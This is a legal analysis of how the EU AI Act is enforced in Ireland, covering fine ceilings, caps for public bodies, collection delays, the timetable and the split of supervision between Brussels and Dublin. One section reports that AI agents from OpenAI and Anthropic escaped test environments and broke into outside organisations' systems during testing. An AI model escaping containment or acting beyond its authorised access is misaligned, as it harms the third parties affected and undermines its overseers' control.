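If a company belongs to a group, its maximum fine probably depends on the whole group's turnover. Article 99 refers to the turnover of the "undertaking", which in EU competition law usually means the whole economic unit. In *ILVA* (2025), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice used the group's turnover to work out the maximum fine. If an Irish subsidiary sells €50 million a year and its worldwide group sells €2 billion, the ceiling for a prohibited practice is €35 million based on the subsidiary's turnover and €140 million based on the group's.

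Head 91 of the Scheme would have let an adjudicator impose the fine on a parent company or subsidiary as well as, or instead of, the company that broke the law. Section 105 of the Irish Act omits this power. If a subsidiary broke the law, a regulator could therefore win a fine based on the group's turnover but have only the subsidiary's assets to collect it from.

### From the ceiling to an actual fine

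The fine can be lower than the ceiling. Under section 105, it must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and the adjudicator must consider the ten factors in Article 99(7), which the Scheme sets out in full. Suppose the Limerick call centre that scored its workers' moods has a turnover of €10 million and a ceiling of €700,000. The adjudicator might have facts like these.

| Factor | The call centre |
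|---|---|
| Nature, gravity, duration and consequences; people affected | Scored 90 workers for eight months and used the scores in appraisals |
| Fines from other AI regulators for the same infringement | None |
| Fines under other laws for the same conduct | A small data protection fine for the same recordings |
| Size, turnover and market share | Small company with little market power |
| Other aggravating or mitigating factors, such as financial gain | Saved one supervisor's salary |
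| Cooperation with the authorities | Switched off the software the day after the first notice |
| Responsibility, given its technical and organisational measures | Had no procedure for checking new software |
| How the authorities found out | An employee complained |
| Intention or negligence | Relied on a salesperson's assurance that the software was legal |
| Action to reduce the harm | Deleted the scores and redid the appraisals |

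Article 99(7) doesn't set a weight for each factor or a starting point for the calculation. On these facts, one adjudicator might reasonably choose €50,000 and another €250,000. An earlier data protection fine is one factor to consider, but the adjudicator doesn't have to deduct it.

The adjudicator must also consider any relevant European Commission guidelines under Article 96. These explain what the law requires, such as which practices are banned, and Article 96 doesn't oblige the Commission to provide a method for calculating fines. Data protection authorities have common EU guidelines that use the seriousness of a breach to set a starting amount, as a share of the maximum fine, and then adjust it. An Irish adjudicator could use a similar method but doesn't have to.

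The Scheme would have allowed Ireland to fill this gap itself. Head 92 would have let the minister prescribe how to calculate fines, and Head 91 listed further factors, including precedents and whether the breach continued after the first notice. The Irish Act drops both provisions. Adjudicators can still consider those factors, because Article 99(7) covers "all relevant circumstances", but consistency will depend on them reading one another's published decisions, and there are likely to be few of these in the first years.

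The Act also seems to prevent adjudicators from letting a company off with a warning. Under the Scheme, an adjudicator "may" impose a financial penalty after finding a breach, whereas section 100 of the Act says that the adjudicator "shall" decide the amount of the fine. The adjudicator could presumably choose a token sum for a trivial breach, but the regulator would do better not to refer such a case.

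### The €1 million cap for public bodies

Ireland used its discretion under Article 99(8) to cap fines on public bodies at €1 million for every type of breach. The Data Protection Act 2018 has the same cap for most public bodies.

The department's argument in the Scheme was mostly about encouraging the use of AI. It wrote that the approach to fining public bodies had to support the national AI strategy's aims of building public trust and enabling adoption. It also reported "no clear trend" among member states on whether to fine public bodies.

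Encouraging trust and encouraging adoption may call for different caps on fines. A low cap may make a hospital manager less afraid to buy an AI system, but people may trust the hospital less if they think it can break the law and pay only a small fine.

A better argument for the cap is that large fines on public bodies mostly move money within the state. Section 106 sends every fine to the Exchequer, the state's central fund. If an adjudicator fined the Health Service Executive €35 million, the money would go from the health budget back to the government that had provided it. Patients could lose services in the meantime, and the Executive has no shareholders to bear the loss.

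The argument against the €1 million cap for public bodies is that some of the most sensitive uses of AI are in the public sector, including emergency triage, welfare decisions and policing. The Health Service Executive spends more than €25 billion a year, so €1 million is less than 0.004% of its budget. A private hospital group with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to 35 times as much for the same prohibited practice. The cap also doesn't help small public bodies, because an agency with a budget of €10 million could be fined €1 million, more than a private company of that size could be.

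Data protection law gives countries the same discretion, and they have used it differently. Germany and Austria generally don't fine public authorities, while Sweden fines them up to 10 million kronor, or roughly €900,000. Under Article 100 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions for breaching the Act. The law firm CMS gives the maximums as €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches.

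Ireland's choice seems reasonable by comparison. A fine near the cap would still embarrass a public body, which probably matters more to it than the money. In June 2025, the Data Protection Commission fined the Department of Social Protection €550,000 over its use of facial matching software, and the decision was widely reported. But a cap that rose with each body's budget would have suited both the Health Service Executive and a ten-person agency better.

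### Do large ceilings lead to large payments?

Ireland's data protection enforcement is already a good test of how large such fines can be. Data protection law allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The Data Protection Commission leads many of the biggest cases in Europe because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed large fines, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, €530 million on TikTok in 2025 over transfers to China, and €405 million on Meta in 2022 over children's data on Instagram. Its fines totalled just over €4 billion between 2020 and the end of 2025. But these fines were well below the legal maximum. The €1.2 billion fine was about 1% of Meta's turnover in the previous year, when the law allowed 4%.

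By early 2026, the Commission had collected about €20 million of that €4 billion, or roughly 0.5%. Most of this came from a single €17 million fine on Meta, and much of the rest from smaller fines, including some on Irish public bodies.

The gap is mainly due to timing. A data protection fine isn't payable until a court has confirmed it or decided an appeal, and the companies appealed against nearly all the largest ones. Several appeals then had to wait for the EU courts. In WhatsApp's case, the Irish regulator proposed a fine of up to €50 million, but other countries' regulators objected. The European Data Protection Board, where the regulators settle such disputes, made the Irish regulator reconsider, and it set the fine at €225 million. WhatsApp challenged the fine in Dublin and the Board's decision in Luxembourg, where the courts first had to decide whether it was allowed to sue.

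The companies may still pay the remaining 99.5% of the €4 billion. If the courts uphold the fines, the money will arrive all at once, years late, but the companies won't owe any part that the courts overturn.

Part of this will happen again with AI. An adjudicator's fine has no effect until the High Court confirms it, and a company facing €140 million has a strong reason to appeal, if only for the delay. Part 6 of the Irish Act has no rule that adds interest for the period before confirmation, so a company that could earn 3% a year on €140 million would make about €13 million during a three-year appeal, enough to cover substantial legal fees.

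Other causes of the gap are weaker under the Irish Act. No European board can order an Irish adjudicator to raise a fine, so the kind of dispute that delayed WhatsApp's case cannot arise. Appeals normally end at the High Court, unless it refers a question to the EU Court of Justice. The EU AI Office, rather than an Irish regulator, will oversee much of the AI that the biggest platforms provide, so fines in the hundreds of millions should be rarer in Ireland.

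The first AI fines that Ireland collects will therefore probably be small, and come from companies and public bodies that don't think an appeal is worth the cost. The public may find it hard to follow what happens to the other fines. Article 99(11) (reproduced on rgpd.com) requires Ireland to tell the European Commission each year what fines it has issued and about any related court cases, but not how much anyone has paid.

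## What can Irish regulators enforce now, and against whom?

In December 2026, Irish regulators can enforce the EU AI Act's bans and transparency duties, mainly against employers, public bodies and smaller AI companies. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Two of the thirteen regulators, Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission, couldn't use the new procedure for fines when the Irish Act came into operation, and there is no sign that this has changed. The European Commission supervises the largest AI companies' models and most of their own products, although many of those companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

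### The timetable

The later dates in this table come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Briefings from before July, including the one Lynch and Davis wrote for members of the Irish parliament, predate the final text and give some different dates.

| From | What applies | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5; the duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Yes |
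| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | Yes, but models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | Yes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Yes |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Yes |
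| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | No |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | No |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities | No |

The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for Annex III uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for products by a year, to August 2028. The Commission had originally proposed these as the latest possible dates, with the rules starting earlier if technical standards were ready. The final text fixes the dates, so companies can plan more easily, but they will have to comply on time even if the standards are late again.

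Even then, most of the EU AI Act will not apply to high-risk AI in machinery, because the Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The Commission must instead add similar requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Health and Safety Authority already enforces that law in Ireland, so it will probably supervise AI in factory robots under it, without using the EU AI Act's fines.

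Makers of other products may also avoid having to meet two versions of the same requirement, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where an existing product law already gives at least equal protection.

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules' start date. According to the recitals, a system counts as already on the market if a single unit was placed there before that date. For example, if a company lawfully sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can sell the same version to new customers in 2029 without meeting those rules.

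This gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and avoid changing them afterwards. It will probably protect fewer systems than it seems to, because developers constantly update AI software and often replace the underlying model. But an inspector from the Workplace Relations Commission will first have to establish when a tool went on sale and what has changed since, and the company may well dispute whether the changes were significant.

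The exemption is temporary for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change. If the Health Service Executive buys triage software in 2027, it could use the software for more than two years before the rules apply.

Providers had a much shorter grace period for marking AI-generated images, video, audio and text so that software can detect them. The delay until 2 December 2026 covered only systems that were on the market before 2 August, although McCann FitzGerald describes the duty itself as postponed. The provider of an image generator launched in September had to mark its output from the first day.

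### What an inspector can act on today

The original bans cover eight practices:

- manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause significant harm
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
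- reading people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer sensitive traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with some exceptions.

The bans that took effect on 2 December treat providers and deployers differently. Providers need reasonable safeguards, and the recitals to the Digital Omnibus give examples such as filtering output and training the system to refuse. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image tool for ordinary work is not in breach, even if the tool produces a nude image by accident.

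The ban on intimate images doesn't cover cartoons, images of people who don't exist, or edits that don't change how much of the body is exposed, such as replacing the background. The ban on child sexual abuse material exempts people with a legal right to produce it, such as police investigators and those testing whether a system complies.

Article 50 imposes four main transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, and mark AI-generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data. About 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on AI-generated content by August, according to McCann FitzGerald. Signing it doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies, so an Irish inspector can still take action against a signatory.

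Inspectors can also stop a dangerous system before the high-risk rules apply, because they can serve a prohibition notice on a risky product without showing a breach of those rules. If a hiring tool consistently rejected women returning from maternity leave, the Workplace Relations Commission could apparently already order the provider to withdraw it. It couldn't seek a fine for poor data or missing documentation until the high-risk rules apply.

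By contrast, the duty to train staff is in force but almost unenforceable. The EU AI Act originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the Digital Omnibus, they need only take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. Article 99 doesn't list this duty among those that lead to fines, and section 71 of the Irish Act doesn't let inspectors serve a contravention notice for it. An employer that does no training would be breaking the law, but an Irish regulator could do little more than ask it to improve.

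### Two regulators without a route to fines

The whole Irish Act came into operation on 31 July 2026, except paragraphs (a) and (e) of one definition in section 78. That definition lists the regulators that can use Part 6, which covers adjudication and fines. In the text published by the Oireachtas, paragraphs (a) and (e) name Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission.

The omission stops a case partway through. Inspectors from the two regulators can still enter premises, demand documents and serve contravention and prohibition notices within their remits. They can apparently also serve the notice of suspected non-compliance that begins the procedure for a fine, because section 79 gives that power to any authorised officer. But section 83 allows a referral to an adjudicator only with the consent of a regulator on the list, and without a referral there can be no finding or fine.

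The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment doesn't explain in its summary of the order why it held the two paragraphs back. Both regulators had earlier suggested that their own procedures might work better, but so had ComReg and the Workplace Relations Commission, whose paragraphs took effect as normal. The government may be waiting for its planned second Act, because the Digital Omnibus moved supervision of much of the AI on large platforms to Brussels. That would explain the delay better for the media regulator than for the Data Protection Commission.

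Being unable to seek fines under the EU AI Act has a limited effect on personal data cases. Suppose a company in Dublin collects millions of photographs from social media to build a facial recognition database, and the Data Protection Commission is responsible for enforcing the Act's ban on this practice. The regulator could serve a prohibition notice and ask the High Court to enforce it. It couldn't seek the Act's fine of up to 7% of turnover, but it could itself impose a fine of up to 4% under data protection law.

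The gap matters more for Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator. If a broadcaster showed a deepfake without disclosing it, the regulator could order the broadcaster to add a label. Ignoring the order would be a crime with a maximum fine of €5,000. Without the gap, the breach itself could lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Broadcasting law and the EU's rules for online platforms give the regulator other powers, but they don't contain the same duty to label deepfakes.

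The newest ban, on apps that "undress" people in photographs, may have the same gap. The Scheme gave no regulator responsibility for these apps, and the most obvious candidates are the two that cannot use Part 6. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment designated more regulators on 31 July. Unless it gave this job to one that can use Part 6, regulators can order an Irish "undressing" app off the market but cannot impose a fine under the EU AI Act.

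The minister can close the gap with a short commencement order. Breaches before then may still be punished, since section 79 covers anyone who "has infringed" the rules. The conduct was already illegal, so a later referral would probably be lawful, although a company would have a reason to contest it. Meanwhile, the gap leaves Ireland in a weak position under Article 99, which requires effective enforcement.

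### Which companies answer to the Commission

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, through its EU AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The unit with these powers had 36 people at the end of July, according to The Next Web (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was taking on another 38 to monitor AI companies.

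The Digital Omnibus also gave the EU AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, a legal category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and X are in this category.

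National regulators keep four kinds of system from the first group:

- AI related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys
- AI in critical infrastructure
- AI provided by police and border authorities, and by financial institutions in connection with their financial services
- AI for the courts.

These exceptions don't apply to the second group, and employment isn't on the list. If LinkedIn uses AI built into its platform to rank job candidates, the EU AI Office is probably responsible rather than the Workplace Relations Commission, even though LinkedIn's European headquarters is in Dublin.

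The EU AI Office supervises the provider, and supervises a deployer only if it is the same company as the provider or belongs to the same group. National authorities still supervise all other deployers, so one product can have a supervisor in Brussels and another in Dublin.

| Case | Supervisor under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Safety of the model behind ChatGPT | European Commission |
| ChatGPT as OpenAI's own product | EU AI Office |
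| An Irish employer that uses ChatGPT to sort job applications | Workplace Relations Commission |
| A Galway start-up's hiring tool built on OpenAI's model | Workplace Relations Commission for the tool; European Commission for the model |
| An AI assistant inside Instagram | EU AI Office |
| A medical device that Google builds on its own model | Health Products Regulatory Authority |

Head 45 of the Scheme dealt with this division of work under the older wording of Article 75, so the EU text is now the safer guide. Under a provision that survives from the older version, an Irish regulator can ask the EU AI Office to obtain information about the model underlying a high-risk system if it can't get that information itself and so can't finish its investigation. Without this provision, the start-up in Galway could fairly say that it didn't know how the model had been trained, and the investigation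 might end there.

A company's address also matters less than it does under data protection law. There, the Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for companies with their main EU base in Ireland. The EU AI Act has no such rule for the products that national regulators supervise, so French regulators can act against a hiring tool sold in France even if its provider is in Dublin. In *A deep dive into the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), Matheson told companies with European headquarters in Ireland to expect dealings with the Irish authorities. That is good advice for a medical device maker, but a company that sells only a chatbot built on its own model will deal mostly with the European Commission.

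#### The EU AI Office's powers

For the products it supervises, the EU AI Office can impose the same maximum fines as an Irish adjudicator, including 7% for a prohibited practice. The 3% figure in most press reports applies to the rules on models. The Office also has powers that Irish regulators lack. It can accept a company's binding promise to comply and close the case, an option similar to one the Irish government removed from its own law. It can fine a company that resists an investigation up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It can recover the full cost of its work from a company that has broken the rules.

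Only the EU's Court of Justice can review these fines, and it can increase them. The money goes to the EU budget, so Ireland wouldn't receive it even if the fined company were based in Dublin.

#### Ireland's part in these cases

An Irish regulator that has good reason to suspect one of these products of a breach can ask the EU AI Office to investigate. The request goes through the AI Office of Ireland and must set out the facts and the suspected breach. The EU AI Office then has four months to reply that it will act or to explain why it won't. Someone who complains to an Irish regulator about a chatbot could therefore wait four months to learn whether the EU AI Office will investigate.

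Ireland will also receive a lot of information from the EU AI Office, which must send a copy of each request for information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the company is based and pass on reports of serious incidents. The Digital Omnibus refers to a single authority, but Ireland has thirteen, so someone will have to decide which one receives the copies. The AI Office of Ireland could do this if the minister designates it.

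If a company in Ireland obstructs inspectors from the EU AI Office, the Irish authorities must help them, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the use of force isn't arbitrary or excessive, but can't question whether the inspection is needed. The Irish Act's warrant procedure for joint investigations doesn't clearly cover an inspection that the Office carries out alone under the new Article 75a.

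The planned second Act could settle this point, which is more urgent for Ireland than for most countries because so many of the companies have offices there.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The Commission's first cases under these powers concern two American developers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later, Anthropic said that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before it gained these powers.

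Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Among other things, the Office asked whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

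Formal investigations could follow in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing them. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisation in the EU.

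The companies' best defence is probably that the incidents happened during research, which Article 2(8) exempts until a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no power over the tests, because a company's safety duties apply to the models it sells, not to every experiment it runs.

The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it offers little protection if the tested model was already on sale. The people quoted by Bloomberg also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and the recitals to the EU AI Act describe this as a duty throughout a model's life, including before its release.

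The Commission could also argue that the exemption doesn't apply, because it doesn't cover real-world testing and the agents reached real companies' systems. But the EU AI Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and the agents' escape from the laboratory wasn't planned, which weakens that argument.

The Commission seems to have a good case about any model that was already on the market and a harder one about unreleased models. If it lost on unreleased models, that would leave a serious gap, because a model can do damage before its release. Irish regulators must apply the same exemption, so the result will also affect what they can do about a start-up's tests. Other laws apply either way. For example, if an agent took personal data during a test, a data protection authority could investigate the company responsible.

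### What else falls outside the EU AI Act

Besides research, the main exemptions depend on what the AI is for and who uses it.

The military exemption depends on what the AI is used for. If the Irish Defence Forces use camera software only to guard a barracks, no AI regulator can inspect it, but the same software in a shopping centre is covered. Open-source systems lose their exemption if they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. Private users aren't deployers, so someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home doesn't break Article 5 as a deployer, but sharing the image without consent is a crime under a 2020 Irish law.

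Ireland also has an exemption that most member states lack, because a protocol to the EU treaties lets it stay out of some EU rules on policing and criminal justice. According to recital 40 of the EU AI Act, Ireland isn't bound by three of the Act's bans when its authorities do certain police and criminal justice work. These are the bans on predicting crime from someone's profile, sorting people by biometric data, and live facial recognition by police in public.

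The exemption applies only where Ireland isn't bound by the related EU rules on police or judicial cooperation, so it's debatable how much ordinary Irish policing it covers. If gardaí (the Irish police) scanned faces in a crowd, the Data Protection Commission might be unable to rely on Article 5 and have to judge the scanning under data protection law instead. Police AI will still have to meet most of the high-risk rules from December 2027.

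### Using other laws: the Grok case

In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Nothing in the EU AI Act clearly banned this at the time, and Ireland had no procedure for imposing fines under the Act.

In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission instead used data protection law to open an inquiry into X's Irish company, because making a sexualised image of an identifiable person involves processing their personal data. The inquiry covers whether the company had a lawful basis for this processing, built data protection into the feature, and assessed the risks beforehand. A regulator would ask similar questions about safeguards under the new ban.

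Coimisiún na Meán has a smaller role. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission leads on the risks that very large platforms create. It opened its own investigation of X over Grok on 26 January, and Coimisiún na Meán is assisting because X has its EU base in Ireland. The maximum fine under the Act is 6% of turnover.

Inquiries like these usually take years, but Irish regulators can sometimes move much faster. In August 2024 the Data Protection Commission went to the High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, and the case ended a month later when X made the commitment permanent. The Commission got this result without a fine because it could ask a judge for an urgent order. Section 72 of the Irish Act similarly lets AI regulators ask the High Court to enforce a prohibition notice.

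If Grok produced the same images now, the new bans would probably apply, but Irish AI regulators wouldn't take the case. Grok runs on xAI's own model and is part of a very large platform, so the EU AI Office would be responsible on both grounds. The Data Protection Commission could still investigate under data protection law, and the authorities would have to take one another's fines into account to keep the total proportionate.

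The Irish system would matter more for a small "undressing" app that a developer builds on another company's model and sells directly. The EU AI Office supervises the underlying model, but national regulators are responsible for the app. If the developer is anonymous and abroad, an order restricting access to the website would probably achieve more than a fine.

### Enforcement so far

No fine under Part 6 of the Irish Act could realistically have become final by early December 2026. The procedure took effect on 31 July. Even in a case that started that day, the fixed time limits alone would have run until late November, and other stages have no time limit.

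An early case could also be under way without the public knowing, because regulators don't have to publish their notices. The first public sign might be a notice on a regulator's website, or an appeal to the District Court by a company that has to withdraw a product.

The first cases will probably concern emotion recognition at work or chatbots that aren't identified as AI, because these rules already apply and the facts are fairly easy to prove. If a regulator served its first notice on 31 July and the case took the 55 weeks estimated for the call centre in Limerick, the High Court would confirm the fine in August 2027.
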